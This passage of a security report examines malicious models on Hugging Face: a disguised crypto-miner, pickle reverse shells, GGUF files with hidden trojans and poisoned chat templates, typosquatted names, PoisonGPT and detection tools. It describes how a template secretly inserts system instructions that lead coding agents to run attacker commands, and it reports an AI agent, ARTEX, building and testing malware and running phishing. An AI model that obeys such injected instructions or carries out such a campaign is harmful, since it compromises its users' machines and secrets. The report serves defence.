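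The attacker later published a variant with a script for escaping from a container, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. On a server that several teams share, a successful escape could expose everyone's work, not just that of the person who tested the model.

### Two waves of repositories

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the connected accounts. A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. Antipov does not make clear whether these are among the 31. If they are, only 12 belonged to the first wave.

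Losing the accounts was a minor setback for the attacker, because the scripts already existed, a new Hugging Face account is free, and a test model doesn't need an established publisher or a history of likes. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from the account htt0118 was still available.

Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged qwen2-tiny. Its scanners, which include ones from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. A visitor could easily have taken the lack of a warning on the page as a sign that the model was safe.

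Pluto did not identify the attacker but believes that they speak Chinese and wanted money. It cites comments in simplified Chinese in the code, control servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the attacker's hours of activity. The comments are fairly good evidence of the programmer's language, unless someone planted them or copied the code. The servers are weaker evidence because people outside China can rent them too.

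### An earlier fake Qwen2 model

A smaller attack had used the same disguise in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory by the people who found it, describes the repository LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model. Its config.json specified a 24-layer Qwen2 model, which by the advisory's estimate would need about 300 MB of weights. The only weight file was 10.2 KB and contained a pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The uploader published it on 27 March. Hugging Face removed it after the finders reported it on 30 March, by which time it had 108 downloads.

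The code was in a pickle, so the attack did not depend on trust_remote_code. The attacker had also saved the file as a TAR archive, an old PyTorch format, instead of the ZIP archive PyTorch uses now. PyTorch could open either, but according to the advisory the scanners expected a ZIP file and could not read this one. Some scans on Hugging Face had found no issue and others were still waiting to run, so the advisory slightly overstates the failure when it concludes that every scanner there missed the malware. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict how weights are opened and should have refused to run the code.

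The uploader saved 12 versions in two days, apparently while trying to get the attack to work. If the uploader loaded the model to test it, some of the 108 downloads were their own. The advisory mentions no victims and no link to the later campaign. The two attacks used the same disguise but different methods and hosting companies, so there is little reason to assume the same person was responsible.

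### What the 28,412 downloads could mean

The lqc_model repository, which had an uninformative name and no known promotion, averaged 36 downloads a day. The later campaign began in September, so qwen2-tiny had been online for at most 58 days by 28 October, and its 28,412 downloads average at least 490 a day. Antipov does not say whether 28,412 is the 30-day figure that Hugging Face displays by default. If it is, the average was about 950 a day or more.

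If the campaign's total was just over 32,000 downloads, the 30 repositories other than the most popular one shared about 3,600, an average of 120 each. The most popular one had well over 200 times that average, although all of them offered much the same thing. The gap between express-exp and its nine sister packages on npm was even larger, and it was strong evidence that express-exp's download count was inflated. The gap is weaker evidence here, because some of the 30 may have been online for only a few days before Hugging Face removed them.

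*Automated server pulls* could explain the count without any fraud. Test servers like those in the earlier example, which load one model repeatedly, each produce 30 downloads a day, so 17 of them would be enough for 490 a day, and 32 for 950. The attacker was targeting this kind of machine. The missing weights may also have raised the count, because a server program that can't load a model may keep trying, and each attempt can request config.json again. A single badly configured server that tried once a minute would reach 28,412 in 20 days, though nobody has reported such a loop in this case.

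*Download inflation* would also explain the count. If Hugging Face is as easy to deceive as npm, faking every download would have taken less than two hours at the rate Tenable reached in its laptop test on npm. The motive is less obvious than it was for the fake Privacy Filter, since users probably don't choose a test model for its popularity. But anyone who sorted the many tiny Qwen2 models by downloads would have found the malicious one near the top. Antipov's account of Pluto's findings includes no evidence of fake downloads comparable to the generated account names that exposed the fake likes in May.

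At least a few of the downloads must have come from real victims, unless the mining income came from somewhere else. The nine machines, which Pluto thought probably belonged to one cluster, stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. They can't have earned anything close to $5,000. If each machine had eight graphics cards and each card earned the attacker one dollar a day, all nine together would have made 30 cents. At that assumed rate, earning $5,000 would take 11 such machines mining for all 58 days, or 625 machines mining for one day.

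The $5,000 is therefore consistent with a dozen infected servers or several hundred. It is Pluto's estimate for the attacker's main wallet, so the attacker may have had more money in other wallets. But some of the $5,000 may have come from servers the attacker broke into another way, or from the attacker's own hardware.

The attacker may also have combined deception with ordinary hacking. Someone who finds an unprotected model server on the internet may be able to make it load a chosen repository with trust_remote_code switched on. The server's owner would never see the model's page, and a tiny repository would suit the attack because it loads quickly. This is speculation, but it would explain why somebody put a miner in a model without weights and gave it such a plain name.

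Automated requests of one kind or another probably make up most of the 28,412, because very few people need a tiny Qwen2 model from an unknown account. The published evidence can't separate honest servers from deliberate inflation. Two sets of records could do so:

| Explanation | Hugging Face's request records | Records of mining and of the attacker's control servers |
|---|---|---|
| A few servers loading the model repeatedly | The same addresses return again and again, often after a restart | Few machines, or none if trust_remote_code was off |
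| Download inflation | Many requests for config.json, few for the Python files | Far fewer machines than downloads |
| Many separate victims | Many unrelated addresses, each of which also fetches the Python files | Many machines, which appear soon after those downloads |

Hugging Face's records alone might not show whether the downloads were real, since a careful attacker could also request the Python files and spread the requests over many addresses. The mining records are harder to fake, because the attacker would need the computing power of 28,412 servers to make 28,412 downloads look like that many infections.

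Evidence about actual victims is sometimes available. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog investigated malicious Hugging Face models in November and found that no real victim had sent anything back to the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* measures a different mining campaign by the number of infected servers, which is far more useful than the number of downloads. Pluto warned that the two numbers were not the same. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 2,428 downloads of other malicious models and called them victims in the title.

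## Trojan-carrying GGUF models and an AI-run campaign, November 2026

As part of Malspark, a security research project, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious repositories of GGUF models. They had 2,428 downloads, which Düzgün called victims. Two of the repositories, from an account named Mir2k, carried a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The other three, from an account named timdedid, targeted AI agents. Two days before the scan, JFrog had caught an AI agent publishing fake models. Neither campaign appears to have used fake likes or reached the trending list.

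Almost all the evidence on the five models comes from Düzgün. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site for people who run models at home, marks the findings as unconfirmed in *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) because Hugging Face had not commented. But Cornelißen (2026) made some independent checks for *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* and found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

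### How a chat template can steer a model

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text. Markers identify the user's messages, the model's replies, and the system message, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the application. A small program called the chat template assembles this text. A GGUF file stores its template near the front, and software such as llama.cpp or LM Studio runs it before every reply. Models in other formats usually keep the template in a separate file.

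Suppose a user asks what photosynthesis is. A normal chat template puts markers around the question and passes it to the model, but a poisoned one can also add a sentence to the system message. The chat window still shows only the question, while the model also receives the attacker's sentence where its instructions normally go. The attacker doesn't have to change the weights, so the model otherwise answers as well as the original. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that people who carefully scan a model's weights almost never look at the template, although it runs on every prompt.

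According to Düzgün, llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine where the usual tricks for reaching the operating system don't work. The attackers therefore used the template only to add text and relied on a person or an agent to run the command.

The timdedid models targeted coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files and run commands. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive to download a script and run it in a hidden window. A model in an ordinary chat program, without such tools, could not have done this. Even in an agent, Cornelißen notes, the attack worked only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

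Laboratory tests suggest that models often follow instructions hidden in their chat templates. Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, poisoned the templates of 18 models from seven families and ran them in four different programs. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models gave out a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, quality didn't measurably drop, so a user who tried the model first would probably have noticed nothing. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, which also needs no training. These experiments didn't measure how often people run a command that a model gives them, which the Mir2k attack depended on.

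### The trojan at the end of the file

A GGUF file starts with a table that lists where each block of weights begins and how long it is. Programs that run the model read those blocks and ignore everything else. An attacker can therefore add data after the last block without affecting the model or causing a warning. This doesn't work with safetensors, because its loader rejects a file that contains more data than its table lists.

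Mir2k used the space for an 11.47 MB Windows program named ollie. In the first model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise programs.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the poisoned template added a system message in French, telling the model to begin every answer with the same line of PowerShell. If the user ran that line, it searched the disk for the model file, copied out the hidden trojan and started it. Loading the model did not start the trojan. The victim had already downloaded the malware with the model, so a company's filter for suspicious downloads would have had nothing to block when the line ran.

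The method's weakness was that users could see the command. A model that answers every question, even one about photosynthesis, with a line of PowerShell looks broken. But people who run models at home often ask them for help with commands, and some may have mistaken the line for a setup step. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) that it was unclear how many people were infected.

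Once run, ollie was more persistent than the infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter, which ran only once. A scheduled task restarted ollie every ten minutes, and it marked itself as critical to the system, so Windows crashed if the user ended it. Düzgün examined the program's code and found that it could take passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam, and mine the cryptocurrency Monero while the computer was idle. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets. Cornelißen adds that it could not read passwords protected by a newer form of Chrome's encryption. The code analysis does not show what ollie actually stole.

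### Why the order of events matters

Mir2k uploaded the models with harmless templates and poisoned them a few days later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k opens the account, creates 14 repositories and uploads the first model, with the trojan but a clean template |
| 24 November | Mir2k uploads the second model in the same state |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart. Malspark's scan counts 1,502 downloads of the five models |
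| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings. The count is now 2,428 |
| 28 November | Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

For the first four days, the models had no trigger, so they would have given normal answers in tests, and a review of the template would have found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the repositories collected downloads, which made them look more established. Similarly, the npm package ambar-src had hundreds of harmless versions before its publishers added malware. A company that approved a Mir2k model on 24 November could have received a different file under the same name on the 27th. To prevent this, Cornelißen recommends recording the exact version and its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and checking every new version.

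Mir2k also lost possible victims because of the delay. Editing a repository doesn't change copies people have already downloaded, so early downloaders had the trojan but not the instruction to start it. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November. Even if they accounted for all 926 downloads added since the scan, they had at least 1,020 when Malspark scanned them. Many of those 1,020 copies probably lacked the instruction.

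Mir2k may not have planned the delay as a disguise. ThreatRoundup notes that the first poisoned template looked for the model in one fixed folder, while the second searched all of the user's files. Mir2k had to correct the trigger within nine hours and may not have finished it when the models went up. The disguise was also only partial, because the hidden program was in the files from the start. A tool that checked for data after the last block of weights could have found it on 22 November.

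Downloads of Mir2k's models rose unusually fast at the end. The models had gained between 1,020 and 1,502 downloads in about four days, or roughly 250 to 375 a day, and then gained most of the 926 in a single day. Nobody has explained the rise. The attacker may have inflated the count, or the models may have become easier to find. Research traffic is another possible cause, since Hugging Face counts requests for GGUF files as downloads and Malspark's scanner requested parts of them. The scan may have added a few downloads, but probably not hundreds.

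### "Uncensored" models and borrowed names

The more popular Mir2k model had 1,488 downloads, which is a lot for an account less than a week old. The models' names probably helped attract downloads. Mir2k's two models were called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF and Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF, and all three timdedid repositories had "uncensored" in their names. "Abliterated" and "uncensored" mean that someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged with such terms in July.

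These models suit an attacker because they seldom come from the company that made the original. A developer who wants Qwen can look for Alibaba's own account, but someone who wants a version that never refuses usually has to trust a stranger. An unfamiliar namespace and a file that differs from the official one are therefore normal. Users may also expect an altered model to behave oddly, and put up with a strange line at the top of each answer.

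One timdedid repository was named qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored but held the same file as the other two, a copy of the small model Qwen3 1.7B. Of Mir2k's 14 repositories, 12 were empty and had names such as Qwen4-27B and DeepSeek-V4. Düzgün suggests that Mir2k was reserving the names of expected models and planned to fill the repositories when people began searching for them. This is plausible for Qwen4, but Mir2k also used the name Llama-4-Scout, a model Meta had released in 2025. An empty repository also doesn't stop other accounts from using the same model name, so its main advantage would have been an earlier creation date.

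### The copy on Ollama

Hugging Face disabled the five repositories for breaching its content policy, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). By then they had 2,807 downloads in total. Some of the last few hundred may have come from people who had read about the malware and wanted to examine it.

A copy of the timdedid model remained available in the public library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Cornelißen found it there on 29 November under the name timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen did not download the model but compared its hash with the one Düzgün had published, and they matched. Hugging Face has no control over Ollama's library, so each hub has to find and remove its own copy.

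People who want to keep using a model from an unfamiliar publisher can replace its chat template. Local Model Watch explains that llama.cpp and Ollama both let users supply a trusted template in place of the one in the file. The trojan would still be on the disk, but the model would no longer generate instructions for the user to start it.

### The AI agent that stole its own keys

JFrog described the second campaign in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a post of 24 November that ThreatRoundup summarises in detail. The whole campaign took place that day. A new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which posed as a tuned version of a small Meta model but contained code for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the attacker tested the code on the machine that had created it. The code collected that machine's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face.

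Those secrets revealed an AI hacking agent named ARTEX that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They included the key it used to pay for the model, its database password and a list of its tasks, which showed it was also running a phishing server. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. Somebody was directing it, but JFrog could not identify them, so it is unclear how many of the decisions were the agent's own.

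The first model had several ways to run its code. Its settings pointed to malicious Python files, which run only if trust_remote_code is enabled, and it also contained two malicious pickles. Its chat template was written to break out of the template engine and run commands directly, which Mir2k's template was not. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickles and the template, though some servers run templates without that protection. The Python files were barely disguised, with names such as modeling_evil.py.

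The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how certain software would react to them. Five hours after the first model, it published mistral-7b-utterance under a new account name. This model contained only Python code, with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories by the end of the day. According to ThreatRoundup's list, these were the two fake models, the nine tests and two repositories for storing stolen data, so only the fake models were meant to deceive anyone.

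Storing the stolen data on Hugging Face made the uploads less likely to be blocked or noticed, because servers that run AI models have good reason to contact the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but not upload to it. Investigators could also see what had arrived in the attacker's repositories, and they found nothing from a real victim. This is better evidence that nobody was harmed than a low download count, though someone could have loaded a model without the upload succeeding.

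The second fake model searched for folders and database settings that together suggested one service for running models. The attacker may have planned to make that service load the repository directly, as may have happened with qwen2-tiny. JFrog's findings don't establish this, but it would explain why the attacker made no visible attempt to attract users.

### How rare are such models?

Malspark's scan gives an unusually clear estimate of how common one kind of attack is, because it covered the whole hub instead of a sample. Of the 3.27 million repositories, 226,310 held GGUF files, and the scanner examined 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious results by hand and left out research examples and security tests. The five that remained can be compared with three totals:

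| Group | Repositories | Malicious share found |
|---|---|---|
| All public models | 3,273,389 | 1.5 per million, or one in 655,000 |
| GGUF models | 226,310 | 22 per million, or one in 45,000 |
| Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | more than 6,500 (July) | at most about 770 per million, or one in 1,300 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it combines a July count with November findings, and the five models may not all have carried those tags. People who look for uncensored models still probably face a much higher risk than other users of GGUF files. The table shows shares of repositories, not downloads.

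Such low rates make automatic detection difficult. A scanner that caught all five models and wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless GGUF repositories would produce about 226 false alarms, and only 2% of the models it flagged would be malicious. Somebody would still have to check each flagged model, as Düzgün did.

The count of five is also a minimum, because the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files. A repository like qwen2-tiny, with its malware in a Python file, would have passed. The scan also covered the hub on only one day, when JFrog's 13 repositories were already gone. Local Model Watch describes other hiding places that Düzgün tested in the laboratory, including blocks of weights that the model multiplies by zero. The scanner could not have detected data hidden there because it read only the beginning and end of each file.

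Reading every byte would also not be enough to find a model trained to misbehave. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which demonstrates such an attack, argues that a harmful behavior in the weights looks like any other ability until a particular situation triggers it. Such a model could send an agent's data to an attacker even if it had a clean template and no hidden program.

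## Lookalike names: near-copies of BERT, fake organisations and abandoned accounts

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is one of the most reused models on Hugging Face, so its name would be worth imitating. Its best-known version has the address google-bert/bert-base-uncased. "Base" is the smaller of the two original sizes, and "uncased" means that the model ignores capital letters. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, counted 10,247 models that depended on BERT, at a time when the hub held little more than 60,000 in all. (A chart caption in the same study gives only 1,673 for the most popular design.)

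An attacker could exploit BERT's reputation by uploading a model under a misspelling of its name, or under the exact name from another account. The attacker could also set up an organisation whose name sounds like Google's, or take over an abandoned account. Software can measure a misspelling fairly easily, but the other tactics are harder to detect.

### Edit distance

Programs that look for typosquatting usually start with the edit distance between two names, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. The near-copies in this table are invented:

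| Invented name | Change | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncasd | One letter dropped | 1 |
| bert-base_uncased | One hyphen swapped for an underscore | 1 |
| bert_base_uncased | Both hyphens swapped for underscores | 2 |
| bert-base-uncaesd | Two neighbouring letters exchanged | 2 |
| goggle-bert/bert-base-uncased | Same model name, misspelt account | 0 for the model, 1 for the account |
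| google-bert-ai/bert-base-uncased | Same model name, longer account name | 0 for the model, 3 for the account |

Some programs use a variant, the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which treats an exchange of neighbouring letters as one step instead of two.

Misspelt model names are less useful to an attacker on Hugging Face than on PyPI, the registry of Python packages. PyPI names have only one part and nobody can take a name that already exists, so an imitator has to change it. On Hugging Face, only an organisation's own members can publish under its name, so an imitator has to use a different account. That account can still give its model the same name as the original, as the publishers of Open-OSS/privacy-filter did with OpenAI's model.

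### Why honest models have nearly identical names

Google also published bert-base-cased, a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones. Its name is two edits away from bert-base-uncased, as is the invented name bert_base_uncased. The names of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B differ only in the digit that gives the model's size. An ordinary software package whose name is one character off a famous one is often worth checking, but an AI model with such a name may just be a different size of the same model.

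Other users add many more such names. Someone who sorts customer reviews might fine-tune BERT (train it further) on examples of that task. They could name the result bert-base-uncased-reviews to show where it came from, or publish it under their own account with the original name unchanged. Others publish compressed copies or copies converted to the GGUF file format. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included.

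Unfamiliar publishers are normal too. According to the same report, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, largely because individuals and small groups adapt and redistribute other people's models. A user who avoided every unknown account would miss much of what the hub offers.

A simple filter based on edit distance would flag some legitimate models and miss some malicious ones. If it flagged every name within two edits of bert-base-uncased, it would catch Google's own bert-base-cased but miss bert-base-uncased-official, a hypothetical name nine edits away that a malicious publisher might well choose. npm uses edit distance to block new packages with names deceptively close to popular ones. The same rule on Hugging Face would stop many people from publishing honest adaptations.

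### How many lookalikes are on Hugging Face?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the first large count in *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*. They compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones, which amounts to about 102 million pairs of names. They also compared 219,812 datasets with the 100 highest on the trending list, and looked for imitations among 127,011 organisations:

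| | Examined | Suspected lookalikes | Rate | Further finding about the lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 1 in 650 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful traits |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 1 in 350 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 1 in 420 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the suspected lookalikes, not of everything on the hub. If the 10.4% applies to all 1,574 models, about 164 had suspicious and harmful traits, or one in 6,200 of the models examined.

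It is less clear how many of the lookalikes the team checked. The study's abstract describes the 42.2% for datasets as "based on sampling" but doesn't say this about the other two percentages. The one for organisations probably comes from a sample too, because no whole number out of 302 produces it (14 would be 4.6% and 15 would be 5.0%). For models, both 163 and 164 out of 1,574 round to 10.4%, so that percentage could come from a full count or a sample, and 164 is best treated as an estimate.

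"Suspicious and harmful" also covers more than malware, so these are not 164 proven attacks. But the count leaves out imitations of models outside the top 100. Attackers often copy new models, which may not have reached the top 100 yet. Li and colleagues reported everything suspicious to Hugging Face.

### ConfuGuard

About nine in ten of the lookalike models in that count had no reported sign of harm beyond their names. A detector needs more information than the name to sort such cases automatically. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) built one, later named ConfuGuard, for Hugging Face and five software registries, and described it in *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries*.

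They began with some 640,000 packages that an earlier detector had flagged because of their names but that contained no malware. The researchers labelled 601 of these by hand. They found an innocent explanation for 464, or 77%, and considered the other 137 possible traps that might receive malware later. The 77% is an error rate for ordinary software packages, not for models. The rate for models could easily be higher, because there are so many honest adaptations.

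ConfuGuard works in four steps:

1. It makes a list of trusted names that attackers might want to imitate. On Hugging Face, a model with 1,000 downloads qualifies.

2. It compares less popular names with this list and keeps pairs that are no more than two edits apart. It also compares their meanings, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for related words. For Hugging Face it compares account names and model names separately.

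3. It looks for innocent explanations in the package's description and history, with the help of a language model. The two packages might have different purposes or the same maintainer, for example.

4. Human analysts review what is left.

Comparing meanings matters because a convincing imitation can be spelled differently from the original. Meta publishes its Llama models under the name meta-llama. The account facebook-llama is seven edits away, outside the limit of two, but anyone who remembers that Facebook renamed itself Meta might trust it.

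ConfuGuard also flagged TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF. The original, from the account TheBloke, had 92,000 downloads a month. The model names are identical, and the account names are two edits apart. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues call the copy suspicious but do not report any malware in it.

In tests, the search for innocent explanations correctly cleared 399 of the 464 harmless packages (86%), but it also cleared 53 of 443 real attacks (12%). A security company then used ConfuGuard for three months. Analysts confirmed 301 threats across all six registries and labelled another 1,260 alerts as false, so about one alert in five was a confirmed threat. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the alerts labelled false include possible traps that the analysts never fully reviewed. An earlier version of the paper says the system helped remove 3,658 packages in a single month. The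 later figure of 301 is probably the better guide, since it counts only confirmed threats. Neither version gives a separate total for Hugging Face.

Only 63 of the 301 confirmed threats contained malware. Another 230 were lookalikes that seemed intended to receive malware later. In earlier research, about 14% of malicious lookalike packages had been online for a while before their publishers added the malware. This figure is an estimate based on the dates of the last versions, because the registries had deleted the packages. With Mir2k's GGUF models, the instruction that started the trojan also appeared days after the upload.

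### What fake popularity does to a detector

ConfuGuard uses download counts to identify trusted names, so inflated counts could undermine its checks as well as mislead people. A fake that reaches 1,000 downloads joins the list of trusted names. ConfuGuard then compares it only with names that have at least ten times as many downloads. Once the fake Privacy Filter showed 244,000 downloads, ConfuGuard would have compared it only with models that had 2.44 million or more. If OpenAI's original had fewer, ConfuGuard would not have compared the two. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues recognise that attackers may inflate their counts. Their partner's analysts can remove a suspicious package from the list, but only after someone notices it.

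Some of the innocent explanations that ConfuGuard checks for would also have fit the attackers already described. It credits a package with active maintenance if the package has more than five versions or a recent update, and the publishers of the npm package ambar-src released 428 versions in two hours. It also has a rule to recognise packages that exist only for testing, and MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny was disguised as one. A copied description can count for or against a repository, because it may indicate either a harmless copy of an open project or a deliberate imitation. The fake Privacy Filter was designed to look like a harmless copy. These are inferences from ConfuGuard's rules, since nobody has published a test of it on these cases.

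*AgentGuard* (2026), which describes a rival detector, raises the same problem more generally, saying that most detectors of this kind assume publishers describe their packages honestly. It cites earlier work that separates features an attacker can easily change, such as the description, from those that are harder to change, such as the package's age. It also criticises ConfuGuard for not examining the files, which makes it difficult to tell an honest near-copy from a malicious one. Relying on age would help against a fake that is a few hours old, but less against someone like Mir2k, who created a dozen empty repositories under the names of well-known or expected models and could have waited before filling them.

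### Fake organisations

An account name can help an attacker more than a model name, because it tells people who is responsible for the files. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a blog post by a security tester, calls the way Hugging Face handles organisations the "number one thing" that makes malicious models a practical attack. The tester had used such models in simulated attacks and in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The tester worries less that malicious models exist, since most would sit unused in an enormous collection, but a familiar company name gives engineers a reason to run one.

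The security company Protect AI found a number of such accounts while scanning more than 500,000 models. According to its *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, the accounts used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe, among others. Several hosted models with malicious code, but Protect AI does not say how many.

One of its two detailed examples is alshaya/mobilenet, a repository presented as the work of Alshaya Group, an international retail company. MobileNet is a family of small image-recognition models. The repository's weights were in a pickle file that, when loaded, collected the user's environment variables and sent them to the attacker's server. These are settings that a program receives from the machine it runs on, and developers often store secret keys for online services in them. Hugging Face's scan showed no warning about the file.

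The attacker may have chosen Alshaya to reach its employees and suppliers, who might use an image-recognition model if they thought a colleague had uploaded it. Few other people would look to a retailer for such a model, but an attacker who wanted access to one company wouldn't need it to be popular with anyone else. Protect AI doesn't discuss the motive, so this is only a possible explanation.

The other example, facebook-llama/custom_code, imitated Meta's account. When a user loaded the model with the trust_remote_code setting on, its Python files contacted an outside server. Protect AI does not describe any theft in this case. Security testers often use a bare request like this to prove that their code has run, and at least one was already using fake Hugging Face organisations in paid work, so some of the accounts may have belonged to testers instead of criminals. Protect AI names neither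 the owners nor any victims, and it sells a scanner that can check whether an organisation is verified. Its examples therefore show that the method was in use, but not how much harm it did.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known fake organisation on Hugging Face was a publicity exercise. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to give one false answer. It then uploaded the altered model under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes the method.

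They altered the model with a published method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A language model contains many large tables of numbers, called matrices, that turn one internal pattern into another. ROME finds the pattern that the model forms when it processes text about a chosen subject, in this case the first man to land on the moon. It then adjusts one matrix so that this pattern leads to a new answer, while other patterns lead to almost the same answers as before. The adjustment is called "rank one" because it equals a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and it is a tiny change compared with retraining. Afterwards, the model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but it answered other questions as usual.

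Neither safetensors nor a ban on remote code would have prevented this, because the false information was in the weights. Huynh and Hardouin tested whether an ordinary benchmark would reveal it by running both models on ToxiGen, which is about hateful language. Their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon, so this was a rather easy test to pass. Ordinary testing can still miss such a change, as they argue, because no benchmark can cover every fact that somebody might have altered.

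The experiment provides much less evidence about names. More than 40 people or programs downloaded the model before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With ‘PoisonGPT’* (2023). The page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not reveal the false answer. Huynh told Vice that most people who downloaded the model had probably heard about the experiment and wanted to try it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that people had dropped the "h" by accident.

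He is probably right. Typosquatting got its name from web addresses, which people used to type by hand. Developers are more likely to copy a model's address from a page or a colleague's code, so a misspelt name works only if they overlook the missing letter in a list of search results. Coding assistants may offer attackers another route. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues point out that language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could register the invented name. The same could happen with model addresses, though none of the documented attacks on Hugging Face seems to have begun this way.

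Hugging Face removed the model for intentional deception. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, agreed that users need better ways to trace where a model comes from, but called the experiment an advertisement. Mithril was about to launch a product that would certify which data and code had produced a model. That product would have addressed the altered weights, but users only need to know who owns the account to deal with the missing "h".

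### What the Verified badge means

Hugging Face lets organisations prove their identity and then displays a "Verified" badge on their pages. In *Organization Verification*, a thread on the company's forum, abdusahmbzuai asked how this worked, and an employee explained that staff did the checks by hand. A later reply said the main requirement was that an organisation enter its web domain and its members have email addresses at that domain.

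In the same thread, a user from the AI company Jina AI complained that someone else had registered jina-ai on Hugging Face and was using the company's logo, and wondered how the account could have passed verification. The employee replied that it hadn't, since anyone can create an organisation and "use the username/name they want for it". The employee offered to ask the owner to hand over the account. Otherwise, the employee suggested, Jina AI could register a slightly different name, such as jinaai, and have that verified, though the real company would then have the name that looked like a copy.

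The badge is therefore good evidence that an organisation is genuine, but a missing badge is only weak evidence that it is fake. In the early 2020s, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues counted just 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or 3.2%. Some of the others may have been waiting for verification, like the two users in the forum thread who wrote that theirs was pending.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a newer overall share. The hub has grown since then, and Li and colleagues' study covered 127,011 organisations, about 20 times as many as the earlier count. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts. That leaves up to 350 companies without one. A user who finds an account in the name of one of these companies has no verified account to compare it with.

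Even where a badge exists, developers who load a model by its address may never see it, because it appears on the website. Protect AI notes that the code cannot show whether a model comes from a verified organisation. A program that requests EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B receives the files with no warning that the name is missing the "h" in EleutherAI.

Hugging Face could check organisation names more easily than model names. Honest users have good reasons to call a model bert-base-uncased-reviews, but very few to call their account goggle-bert. Li and colleagues found only 302 suspected lookalikes among all the organisations they examined, so a small team could review them all by hand. Keeping up with new registrations would be harder, and comparing spellings would still miss an account like alshaya, which uses the company's exact name.

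### Abandoned accounts

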